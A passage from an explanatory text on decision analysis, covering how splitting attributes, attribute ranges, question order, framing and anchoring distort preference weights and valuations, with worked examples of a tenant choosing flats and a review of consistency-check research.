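| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any others under four category headings | 3.56 |

Students rated the added objectives as highly as the original ones. Bond and colleagues advise people to list their objectives on their own, try to roughly double the list, and only then look at a ready-made one.

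But a list can get longer without becoming more complete. In the experiment with sample objectives, a third group wrote their first list under category headings. They listed 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for the group without help, yet both groups missed 7.9 objectives on the master list. Bond and colleagues concluded that the headings had made the lists more specific but not more complete. The students with a target of nine could also have reached it partly by splitting one goal into several. Splitting goals would be harmless in a list of reminders, but it can change the result of an additive model.

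### How splitting an attribute can change the winner

In theory, dividing an attribute should make no difference, because the weights of the parts should add up to the weight of the whole. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested this with sets of three objectives, describing each set with three, four, five or six attributes so that some objectives had more detail than others. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives with more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods but was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

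An invented example shows how this can reverse a decision. Of the flats a tenant is considering, flat A has the best rent and the worst location, while flat B has the worst rent and the best location. She gives rent a weight of 0.55 and location 0.45:

V(A) = 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55

V(B) = 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.45

Flat A wins. Now suppose an analyst splits location into quietness and distance to the shops, and B is best on both. The tenant gives 100 points to rent and 75 to each part of location, so the weights become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30:

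V(A) = 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.40

V(B) = 0.40 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.60

Flat B now wins by a wide margin, although neither flat has changed. The tenant would have had to give quietness and shops only about 41 points each to keep the original balance.

Her second answer may be right. Weber and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to detailed attributes because these stand out and come to mind more easily. A master list helps people remember forgotten goals in the same way. Perhaps the word "location" did not make the tenant think of noise, so 0.45 was too low. Or perhaps 75 felt like a suitable number for something fairly important. The analyst can find out more by asking whether she prefers the best rent or the best location, including quietness and shops. If she still prefers the best rent, the analyst has good reason to doubt the 0.60.

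Pöyhönen's experiments give some support to the idea that people pick numbers that feel suitable. People tended to use round numbers in regular steps, which showed the order of the attributes but little about the distances between them. Swing weighting starts by giving the most important attribute 100 points, and someone might give four attributes 100, 90, 80 and 70. Another method starts by giving the least important attribute 10 points, and the same person might then give 10, 20, 40 and 70. The top attribute gets a weight of 0.29 with the first set of numbers and 0.50 with the second.

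Jacobi and Hobbs offered a different explanation in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007). They had employees of an electric utility weight the environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system, once all together and once level by level. The results were consistent with the idea that people start by giving every attribute equal weight and then adjust too little.

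Suppose the tenant moves only halfway from equal shares to the weights she would settle on after careful thought. Splitting location raises its equal share from 1/2 to 2/3, so the weight she states for it rises by half the difference, or about 0.08. That is less than in the example above, but it would raise location's weight from 0.45 to 0.53, past the 0.5 above which B wins.

Splitting an objective into attributes does not affect everyone's weights in the same way. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, criticised earlier researchers for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. In data that Pöyhönen reports, a group gave one broad objective a weight of about half on average, but gave its four attributes a combined 0.64. One member was almost consistent, with weights of 0.77 and 0.79. In the same research, splitting an attribute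 lowered its weight for some people and raised it for others, so an analyst cannot correct the answers by subtracting a standard amount.

Telling people about the fault is not enough either. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*, cite experiments in which the effect persisted even though researchers told participants to avoid it. They also examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions and concluded that the structure of the list can substantially influence the weights. This evidence is harder to interpret than an experiment, since people may describe an objective in detail because they care about it. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of a general tendency towards equal weights, which counts somewhat against the explanation that Jacobi and Hobbs favoured.

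### Ranges and tradeoffs

Weights also have to change when the range of an attribute changes. Suppose the job-seeker thinks a €10,000 rise and a 50-minute cut in her journey are equally valuable, so salary and journey have equal weights. Then a new offer of €90,000 makes the salary range five times as wide. If every extra euro is worth the same to her, the weights should now be 0.83 for salary and 0.17 for the journey. If she leaves them at 0.5 each, the shorter journey counts as worth €50,000 a year instead of €10,000. The new offer could then reverse the order of the two old ones, even if she doesn't intend to take it.

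In an experiment that varied the attribute ranges, von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires with both methods tested (*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, 1993). The shortfall was larger when people directly stated how many times more important one attribute was than another, and smaller with a regression procedure. Marttunen and colleagues cite evidence that showing the ranges explicitly reduces this shortfall, which is an argument for swing weighting over general questions about importance.

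In the tradeoff method, people adjust one attribute of an option until that option is exactly as good as another, without using importance points. A tenant might start from the highest rent and lower it until the saving is worth as much as moving from the noisiest street to the quietest. People may stop adjusting too soon, like the students who set prices on bets. The tenant would then give quietness too little weight compared with rent.

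Sun and colleagues tested the method with 336 people and a choice of apartments with three attributes. The weights depended significantly on whether people compared attributes with the most important one or the least important one. Combining both sets of comparisons reduced the bias.

Even careful tradeoffs may disagree with what people choose, because of the prominence effect. The more important attribute counts for more in a choice than in a matching task, where people fill in a missing figure to make two options equally good. In the best-known experiment, published by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic in 1988, people compared two road-safety programmes. One would limit annual casualties to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% favoured the programme with fewer casualties. Others were shown only one of the costs and filled in the other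 to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties at the original prices. For example, someone who wrote $40 million in place of $55 million did not think that programme was worth its actual cost.

Tversky considered results of this kind perhaps the main reason to think that people construct preferences. Someone choosing between the programmes can simply decide that lives come first, but matching requires working out an exchange rate between lives and money. An analyst who based the weights on matching would therefore recommend the cheaper programme, even though most of the public chooses the other. The choosers may have given too little attention to the extra $43 million, or the matchers may have focused on the money because they had to fill in an amount. Neither the experiment nor a more detailed list of attributes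 can show which explanation is right.

### Working with more than one structure

These faults are not a good argument for going back to unaided choice. Someone who chooses without a list still leaves out some objectives and gives more weight to others, but nobody can see which. The evidence supports a procedure in which people can see the structure and change it:

- People should write their own list first. They should then try to add a specific number of objectives, and only after that look at suggestions, including attributes that an AI system proposes.
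- Before weighting, they should merge items that are routes to the same goal.
- Every question about weights should state the worst and best levels, and the analyst should ask again if a new option widens a range.
- The analyst should try at least two structures, for example with location as one attribute and as two. With the tradeoff method, people should make comparisons with both the most and the least important attribute.
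- If the winner changes, people should see both results and be free to revise the list as well as the weights.

Pöyhönen recommends a similar dialogue, in which the analyst divides an attribute partway through and asks the person to explain any inconsistency. Understanding the method may also help, and the practice tasks for the oyster habitat managers were meant to ensure that they understood it. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, people who learned more about the method showed less bias, but the groups were small. Pöyhönen also warned that nobody yet knew whether a skilled analyst was enough to prevent these faults.

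Sometimes the structures will still disagree after the person has revised everything. Pöyhönen describes a technique called preference programming, in which people give a range for each weight instead of a single number. They narrow the ranges until one option beats the others for every weight in those ranges. If the tenant can say only that location deserves a weight between 0.45 and 0.60, her answers do not settle the choice between A and B. But suppose a third flat, C, scores 0.7 on rent and on both parts of location. Its total is 0.7 whatever the weights, while A can reach at most 0.55 and B at most 0.60. She can choose C without deciding exactly how much location matters to her.

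## What does looking at a choice from several perspectives do?

Trying two lists of attributes, as the tenant could with her flats, is one way of looking at a choice from more than one perspective. The same advice can also mean four other things, each aimed at a different fault:

- People can see the options side by side, which should help with attributes that are hard to judge when an option stands alone.
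- They can consider substitutes and the limits of their budget. This is the remedy for the myopic decision frame.
- They can read the same facts described in different ways, so that their answer does not hang on one choice of words.
- They can hear or list reasons for each side, which should correct a one-sided search of memory.

### Options side by side

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which people imagined they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer who could write in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the past two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Some people saw both candidates and others saw just one, and everyone said what salary they would pay each candidate they saw.

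| | 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 programs, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| People who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

People valued the experienced programmer more than the other one when they compared the two, but much less when they judged each alone. Everyone answered in dollars, so this reversal, unlike the reversals with bets, can't come from a change of response mode.

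Hsee and colleagues explain this by how easy each attribute is to evaluate. Students know that 4.9 out of 5 is excellent, but few could say whether 70 programs is a lot unless they also saw a candidate who had written 10. Knowing the average or range of an attribute can also help people evaluate it. For example, two applicants to a business school might score 610 and 590 on an admission test. People who know only that higher is better, and who see one applicant each, should rate them about the same. If they know that the average is 600, one score looks good and the other poor. If they know that scores run from 550 to 650, the gap looks larger than it would on a range of 400 to 800. Swing weighting requires stating the worst and best levels of each attribute, so it should give people some of the information they would get from comparing options.

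For the programmer, the joint answer looks better, since an employer presumably cares about experience and only needed help reading the number. The better answer is less clear in another of their examples, where people took the role of a homeowner settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave the homeowner $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave them $500 each. When people saw the two together, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating. The extra $100 is easy to see when the settlements are side by side. But the homeowner will go on living next door to someone who got $200 more, and the rejected settlement won't be there for comparison. The separate ratings may be a better guide to how living with the settlement will feel.

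When people see an option alone, they still compare it with similar things that come to mind. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues*, point out that people call a subcompact car small and a bald eagle big. They also report an experiment on punitive damages, which a court can make a wrongdoer pay as punishment on top of compensation. The 114 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about a child seriously hurt because of a faulty safety cap, a business fraud, or both. Those who judged only one case set a median of $2 million for the child's injury and $5 million for the fraud. Among those who judged both, the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud, and 75% set higher damages for the injury. Apparently, the fraud seemed serious compared with other frauds but minor compared with a child's injury.

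Comparing problems has this effect only when they come from different categories. In a study by Kahneman and Ritov, one group said how much they would pay to deal with various problems, considering each independently. Of those who gave different sums for an ecological problem and a public health problem, only 41% offered more for the health problem. Another group had to choose which of two programmes to keep, one for each problem, and 66% of their choices favoured health. When both problems came from the same category, choosing and paying gave much the same result. A survey that compares one environmental programme with another may therefore leave out the comparison that would change people's minds.

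### Other claims on the same money

*Valuation of Multiple Environmental Programs* (Payne, Schkade and colleagues, 2000) tested what it takes to make people consider their budgets. Each person evaluated five environmental programmes in two sessions, two weeks apart, and saw them in the same order both times. In one session, people said how much they would pay for each programme. In the other, they answered attitude questions about how important and how serious each problem was, how much use they would get from the programme, and how much it mattered for future generations, and then ranked the five. Half the people did the money session first. Half lived in Texas and half in North Carolina, and the researchers chose the migratory birds and the red wolf to give each group something close to home.

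People gave a high value to whichever programme they priced first, and this design makes it hard to attribute that to ignorance of the others. Those who did the money session second had already read about all five programmes, seen pictures of them, rated their importance and ranked them. According to the Environmental Law Institute proceedings, the effect appeared in this group too.

The psychologists Weber and Johnson suggest a possible reason in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*. Most people can quickly say roughly what a flight from Los Angeles to Chicago costs, but they struggle to name something that costs $400. People seem to remember goods in well-organised categories, and to have no such category for things they could buy with $400. When people in the researchers' laboratory set prices on mugs, they said a lot about the mug, much less about the money, and almost nothing about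 other uses for the money. This evidence is informal, partly from pilot tests, but it fits the five-programme result. People who read a reminder that money has other uses may not think of any, whereas people who have just promised a sum to the salmon have one in mind.

People may have good reason to value a health programme less when a survey asks about it second. *Do order effects matter in willingness to pay studies of health care*, a paper on surveys of patients and the public, separates two cases. If people would get the second programme as well as the first, they can reasonably offer less for it, because they would have less money left and perhaps less need of it. If only one programme will go ahead, neither reason applies and the order should make no difference.

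The effect on the total is harder to defend. Write WTP₁ for what a person would pay for a programme in first place and WTP₂ for second place. Hewitt put the two-programme version of the result this way, where A is the more highly valued programme:

WTP₁(A) + WTP₂(B) > WTP₁(B) + WTP₂(A)

Suppose someone would pay $50 for preventing oil spills if it came first and $30 if it came second, and $25 for the wolves if they came first and $20 if they came second. Starting with oil spills gives a total of $50 + $20 = $70. Starting with the wolves gives $25 + $30 = $55. The person ends up with the same two programmes either way, so a limited budget can't explain the $15 difference. Economists Carson and Mitchell had argued that a package should be worth the same regardless of the order in which a survey lists its contents. Hewitt doubted that the new result contradicted them, because their claim was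 about one price for the whole package, while Payne's team had added up separate prices.

People don't always value a problem less when they consider it second. Kahneman and colleagues asked 261 Austin residents what they would offer to help with damage to coral reefs and a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. They told people to treat the second problem as the only cause they would be asked to support, which should have kept the first offer from reducing the second. The average offer for the reefs was $45 when they came first and $59 when they came second. For the cancer, it was $69 when it came first and $109 when it came second. The cancer gained more, as the researchers had predicted, since people could now see that it was a health problem and the other was not. A second valuation can thus reflect both a comparison and a shrinking budget, and one may raise the value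 while the other lowers it.

How far people divide their money also affects the values they state. Kemp and Maxwell found that people would pay $85 for protection against oil spills off Alaska when they considered nothing else. When people first named a sum for environmental programmes in general and then split it up, they gave oil spills $0.29, almost 300 times less. People who divide a sum have certainly thought about competing claims, but the figure they reach may depend a lot on how the researcher drew the categories, much as with the splitting of attributes.

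The attitude questions separated the five programmes better than the sums of money people offered, and they also agreed more closely with one another than with those sums. Kahneman and colleagues report that, within one person's answers, the median correlation was 0.69 between two rating scales but only 0.51 between a rating scale and the sums of money. The sums were not entirely random, since people with higher incomes offered more, and ratings can't show whether any programme is worth what it costs.

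### The same facts in other words

People judge fried ground beef differently when it is labeled 90% lean than when it is labeled 10% fat. Weber and Johnson, who cite this finding by Levin and Gaeth, think each description makes different facts about the beef easier to recall. Showing both descriptions is an obvious remedy, because they give the same information.

The choice between logically equivalent descriptions can still convey information, and Weber and Johnson cite work by McKenzie and colleagues on this. Someone who calls a glass half empty may be hinting that it used to be full. If a surgeon says that 90% of people survive an operation, without mentioning that 10% die, the patient may reasonably conclude that the surgeon favours operating. In a survey, the wording usually carries no such advice, and a respondent who reads some into it is mistaken. Giving both descriptions removes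 this false hint. It would also remove the surgeon's real hint, so a surgeon who gives both should probably tell the patient directly what she recommends.

Two opposite descriptions of a choice may not cancel out, because a person reads one first and may form an impression before reaching the other.

### Reasons for and against

Query theory gives a more exact account of why the first thing counts for so much. In Weber and Johnson's version, people build a preference by putting a series of questions to their own memory, usually without noticing:

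1. They group the questions by side. For example, someone choosing a CD first recalls what she likes about it and turns to its drawbacks only when she runs out of good points.
2. The task sets the order. Choosing a CD brings its merits to mind first, and rejecting one brings its faults. The owner of a house who has to name a price starts with its good features, while a buyer may start with the damp.
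3. Recalling one set of answers makes the competing set harder to recall for a while. Something similar happens when you have almost remembered your new phone number and a shop assistant reads out your old one.
4. The side that went first therefore supplies more of the reasons, and the preference leans towards it.

In the 1980s, Hoch ran experiments to test the effect of order. Everyone listed both reasons why they would buy a product in the future and reasons why they wouldn't, and then predicted whether they would buy it. Half began with the reasons for buying and half with the reasons against. Whichever list came first was longer, and people who started with the reasons for buying were more likely to predict a purchase.

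When Hoch put a gap between listing the reasons and making the prediction, the list that people had written second became the more influential one. This supports the idea that the interference is temporary. It also means that no order is neutral in an interview, and that which list has more influence can depend on how soon the person has to answer.

Weber and Johnson suspect that the same process contributes to loss aversion, the tendency to mind giving something up more than one would enjoy getting it. It is a common explanation for why owners usually ask more for an object than buyers will pay. If the order of the questions is partly responsible, this gap should shrink when sellers consider the object's faults first and buyers consider its merits first.

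Reversing the natural order does help in a related task. People asked how confident they are in an answer tend to think first about why it is right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were less overconfident if they first listed reasons they might be wrong. The researchers could call this an improvement because they could count the correct answers. A seller who first considers a mug's faults may name a lower price, but there is no correct price against which to judge whether hers has improved.

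### Who chooses the perspectives, and in what order?

Someone has to select and order the perspectives people consider, whether that is a lawyer, an analyst or an AI system leading a conversation, and the selection can steer people as strongly as a single frame. In the experiment with the fraud case, the median award was a tenth as large when people thought about an injured child. A lawyer defending the company would want the jury to think about that child, while the lawyer on the other side might prefer a comparison with some petty fraud. Both could say they were offering the jury a wider perspective. Selecting several perspectives may even steer people more effectively than a single frame, since people who have looked at several sides have less reason to suspect that anyone has influenced them.

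Researchers often put the items in random order. Across a large group, this keeps any one programme from benefiting more than the others from being listed first, and it allowed Payne's team to measure the effect. But it doesn't remove the effect. If every respondent were like the person who would pay $50 to prevent oil spills when that programme is listed first and $30 when it is listed anywhere else, the average in a survey of five programmes would be (50 + 4 × 30) ÷ 5 = $34, because oil spills would come first for a fifth of respondents. In a survey of two programmes, the average would be $40. The programme's average value depends on the length of the list even though every order is equally likely. Random order helps a single patient choosing a treatment even less, because the patient sees only one order and is exposed to its bias.

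The researcher would also have to randomise more than the valuation questions. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys*, which used an online survey about climate change, found order effects from attitude questions that people had answered earlier. *Two valuation questions in one survey*, which compared four versions of a questionnaire, found only some evidence that the sequence mattered, but a researcher can't know beforehand how much it will matter in her own survey.

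Hoch's task was balanced, meaning it gave each side the same space, but the order still swayed participants. Equal space is also a poor measure of fairness when one side has better reasons, and a two-sided format leaves out anyone who wants a third option. An analyst working with one person can at least go through the reasons in one order, wait some days, and then go through them in the other. If the preference changes, both will know it depends on the order, although they won't know which answer to trust.

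People could also revise their earlier answers once they have seen all the programmes. In *Sequence Effects in the Valuation of Multiple Environmental Programs*, Longo, Hoyos and Markandya studied surveys that allow such revisions, and they note that officials dividing a budget may want values that don't depend on the order of the questions. Revision is useful for the first programme, because people price it before the others have become real to them. But if the first price has anchored the later ones, people would need to reconsider all their answers.

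Letting people add their own perspectives takes some power away from the analyst. They should probably do this before the analyst suggests any, since students listed a narrower range of objectives when they were given examples. But people don't choose comparisons impartially either. Weber and Johnson cite experiments by Russo and colleagues in which people leaned towards one option very early and then explored the alternatives in a way that favoured it. Someone who has half decided on a job in Lisbon may compare it with the dullest offers she has had. It would help to also ask her which comparison a friend who opposed the move would choose.

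Kahneman and colleagues thought that comparisons are most likely to make answers more rational if the context is broad and someone has selected it impartially. Sometimes the decision determines which options to compare. An agency with one budget and five programmes can ask people about those five, and a doctor can describe the treatments available to the patient. A court valuing a polluted lake has no such list. For cases like this, Kahneman and colleagues proposed a permanent scale of a few imaginary examples of environmental damage, ranging from slight to severe. Experts and politicians would agree on a dollar value for each example in advance. After a real spill, members of the public would compare it with the examples, and its rank among them would determine the amount of damages. Someone would still have to choose the examples, but they would do so before knowing which company would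 have to pay.

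## What can consistency checks detect, and what do they miss?

An analyst who has helped someone look at a choice from several perspectives will usually have several answers, and they may not fit together. A consistency check tests whether they do. It doesn't require a correct answer for comparison, which is useful for goods that have no market price. Analysts use five main checks:

- Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
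- Agreement between response modes requires the same order of options whether people choose, rate or price them. Preference reversals are failures of this check.
- Sensitivity to amount requires people to value more of a good thing more highly, though not necessarily in proportion.
- Repetition means asking the same question again after a delay, preferably once people have forgotten their first answer.
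- Sensitivity analysis varies the scores and weights, as in the last step of valuing the lake. An analyst can't learn from it whether an answer is wrong, only whether an error would change the decision.

### One journey, two prices

Suppose a tenant is comparing flats with rents from €800 to €1,400 a month and journeys to work of 10 to 40 minutes. In the swing weighting, she gives 100 points to moving from the highest rent to the lowest, and 100 points to moving from the longest journey to the shortest. A saving of 30 minutes is therefore worth as much to her as €600 a month. If every minute and every euro counts equally, the value of ten minutes is:

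(points for journey ÷ points for rent) × (€600 ÷ 30 minutes) × 10 minutes = €200 a month

The analyst then asks what she would pay each month to live ten minutes closer to work, and she says €80. To match that answer, she should have given the journey only 40 points.

Sensitivity analysis shows when this matters. If a flat ten minutes closer costs €50 more, she should take it on either figure, and if it costs €250 more, she should refuse it on either. At €120 more, the decision depends on which figure the analyst uses. There are several ways to deal with the conflict:

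| What the analyst does | What this assumes |
|---|---|
| Keeps €80 and lowers the journey to 40 points | The weights are wrong, perhaps because she overlooked how wide the range of rents was |
| Keeps €200 and drops the direct answer | The direct answer is wrong, perhaps because she started from the price of a monthly travel pass |
| Uses the average, €140 | Both answers contain random errors of similar size, and neither is biased |
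| Scores some minutes more highly than others | Both answers are right, and the straight-line scoring is wrong |
| Asks her to choose between two flats that differ by ten minutes and €140 | Her choices are more reliable than her weights or prices |
| Works with a range from €80 to €200 | Either answer could be right |

The analyst should first check whether the two answers conflict. The tenant may have been thinking of a cut from 20 minutes to 10, which would hardly change her day, while a cut from 40 to 20 would let her take her daughter to school. She could then value the smaller cut at €80 and the larger one at €520, which adds up to the €600 in her weights.

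If the answers conflict, averaging them hides the problem. Asking for a choice introduces the prominence effect, which favours whichever attribute she thinks is more important. It is usually better to show her both figures and ask what she had in mind. If she says she hadn't realised that €600 a month comes to €7,200 a year, the analyst has a specific reason to distrust the weights.

### Do people want to be consistent?

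A check like this can catch a misread range or a typing error before it affects a decision. It also gives the tenant a chance to reconsider her answer about a tradeoff she may never have thought about before. But these benefits depend on her wanting her answers to be consistent, and tenants might care less about consistency than decision theorists do.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students, and six axioms, the basic rules of standard choice theory. Their axioms included transitivity and one they called consistency, which requires people to make the same choice whenever they face the same pair of options.

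For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied to their choices between lotteries, with real money at stake, or to choose for themselves. They also saw the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". On average, about 85% accepted a rule and 11% accepted an opposite, so they weren't agreeing with everything.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked many of these choices because people in earlier studies had broken the axioms when making them. Accepting an axiom did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

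Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. In the 468 conflicts with an axiom, they changed their choices to fit it 47% of the time, dropped it 13% of the time and left everything as it was 37% of the time. They changed their choices more often for the two rules closest to an analyst's checks, in 66% of conflicts with transitivity and 79% of those with consistency.

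*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed these data one axiom at a time. Some people may change their choices to fit any rule they have accepted, so the opposite rules provide a baseline. People corrected their choices significantly more often for the axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the rule that removing an option nobody chose should not change the choice among the rest. For the consistency axiom, the data contained only seven conflicts with the opposite rule, too few for a useful comparison.

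Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about removing options on 451 people online. Participants who accepted the rule and then broke it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms the effect, but most violations remained. Since 51% of participants had accepted the opposite rule, many may not have understood what they were accepting.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd opposites had made the axioms look more attractive. They left them out and used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In this set, one random draw determines what all three lotteries pay:

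| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates regret might choose B over A, because A could pay €5 when B would have paid €14. The same person might choose C over B to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and A over C to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. These choices violate transitivity, but each has an understandable reason. In 1991, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found this exact cycle in 21% of 100 people, using similar lotteries.

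Herweg and colleagues let 237 people review all their choices, whether or not they had broken an axiom. They called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and endorsed the axiom in the end, and intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and rejected it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional.

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck arises because the studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider only if they had accepted the axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their analysis to such people, the share of transitivity violations that were intentional fell from 73% to 43%. So people who say they want to be transitive often regard their violations as mistakes, but others never wanted to follow the rule. An analyst who finds a violation therefore has good reason to show it to the person,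 but not to correct it without asking.

### Failures that come from noise

People with stable preferences can also fail a check, because their answers contain random errors. Suppose 100 people all prefer a safe bet to a risky one. Choosing is easy, so 90% of them choose the safe bet. Pricing is harder, so only 60% put a higher price on it. If the errors are independent, 36 people will choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one, and 6 will do the opposite. This looks like the lopsided pattern in the gambling experiments, even though nobody's preference changed.

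Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected one model of random error for their 1971 data, but O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that group totals are generally a weak test. They gathered 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. In about 70% to 80% of these, people chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones differed significantly from what stable preferences could produce.

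The recent papers collected choices and valuations from the same people, which allows a more powerful test. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and errors both follow a normal distribution, and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The two response modes therefore probably do differ, though the rejections could also mean that the assumption about normal distributions is wrong. The differences had no general direction, since people were more cautious when choosing in about half the groups and when valuing in the other half.

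An analyst can get some idea of how noisy a person's answers are by repeating a question. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people in many experiments choose differently when they face the same risky decision again. The gap between €80 and €200 may be little more than noise if the tenant says €80, €150 and €190 on three different days, but it needs another explanation if she says €80, €85 and €75.

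### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

More seriously, people can pass the checks with values that have no sound basis. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) had 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listen to an unpleasant high-pitched noise for 30 seconds. The researchers asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked a second group the same question about 50 cents, and didn't ask a third group. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. They did this three times for each length, under a payment rule designed to reward honest answers.

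The average price was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 44 cents in the group without a figure and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. Within each group, the prices were orderly. Across the experiment, people asked for an average of 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds.

These people would have passed a test of sensitivity to amount. The experiment also included a consistency check. After naming each price, people answered on the computer whether they would accept 5 cents less and whether they would accept 5 cents more. If their answers didn't fit the price, the computer prompted them to reconsider. The check did not remove the effect of the first figure, and the groups' prices did not converge over the nine rounds.

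Ariely and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary products. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each item for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then what was the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

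Their explanation is that people often have a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a better one. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she will then say that the better one is worth more than $25. Someone who remembers all her choices and accepts transitivity can always avoid violating it, even if her first choice was arbitrary.

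Agreement between people is not a reliable safeguard either. In another experiment, small groups bid against each other for payment to listen to the noise, after considering a figure of either 10 cents or $1. Bids within each group converged, but the average payment per sound was 8 cents after the low figure and 59 cents after the high one.

Comparing people who had started from different figures exposed the problem. Comparing separate groups can also show more about how sensitive people are to quantity. Ariely and colleagues cite a study by Frederick and Fischhoff of what people would pay for household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. Quantity affected prices 2.5 times as much when each person priced both a small and a large quantity as when separate groups priced one each. Asking one person about both is an easier test to pass, because people who see both quantities know that their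 prices should differ.

Later studies have often found weaker anchoring effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) reported a rerun of the noise experiment, with a 29% difference between the 10-cent and 50-cent groups. This was about half the original effect and not statistically significant. But Data Colada, a blog about research methods, pointed out that the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or one much larger than the original.

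Larger collections of evidence suggest that anchoring is real but less dependable than the first experiments implied. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early work. Paying people according to their answers made no discernible difference. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that anchors reliably affect estimates of facts, but that studies of preferences have given inconsistent results.

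An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that an arbitrary starting number will triple someone's valuation. But even a moderate effect is a problem for consistency checks, because the number can raise all of a person's answers together without making them contradict each other.

In one of the noise experiments, people also ranked the sound against annoyances such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The starting figure had changed their prices by more than $2 on average, but it had no significant effect on the ranking. This somewhat supports the advice to ask about relative importance and convert to money later.

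### Stability that comes from the questions

Answering questions can make a preference more stable. Hoeffler and Ariely found in 1999 that people's preferences became more stable as they made repeated choices in an unfamiliar area. One of the noise experiments shows how preferences can stabilize around an arbitrary starting point. Ariely and colleagues played 44 students three different unpleasant sounds, each paired with a hypothetical offer. The offers rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the others.

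For the first sound, 55% of students accepted 10 cents and 73% accepted 90 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. By the third sound, 41% accepted 10 cents and 82% accepted 90 cents. The students now responded to the offers much as people with a definite minimum price would. But although both groups had seen the same three figures by then, those who had started with the 10-cent offer asked for an average of 45 cents for the third sound, while those who had started with the 90-cent offer asked for 63 cents.

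A person's values can also shift to fit the choice she is about to make. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people re-evaluate attributes to support the option they are coming to favour, and that this shift later fades. Someone who is leaning towards a job with a long commute may decide that commuting isn't so bad and that interesting work matters more than she had thought. If an analyst asks for her weights then, the weights she gives will agree with her choice because the choice has influenced them.

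The timing of a check therefore affects what it can detect. If the analyst repeats a question after ten minutes, the person may remember her answer or still be influenced by the same shift. After a month, the shift may have faded, but she may also have learned something new or changed her mind for a good reason. It helps to ask for the weights before she sees the options and again some time after she has chosen. If the two sets agree, the shift is a less likely explanation. If they differ, the analyst can ask what changed.

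### What to infer from a pass or a failure

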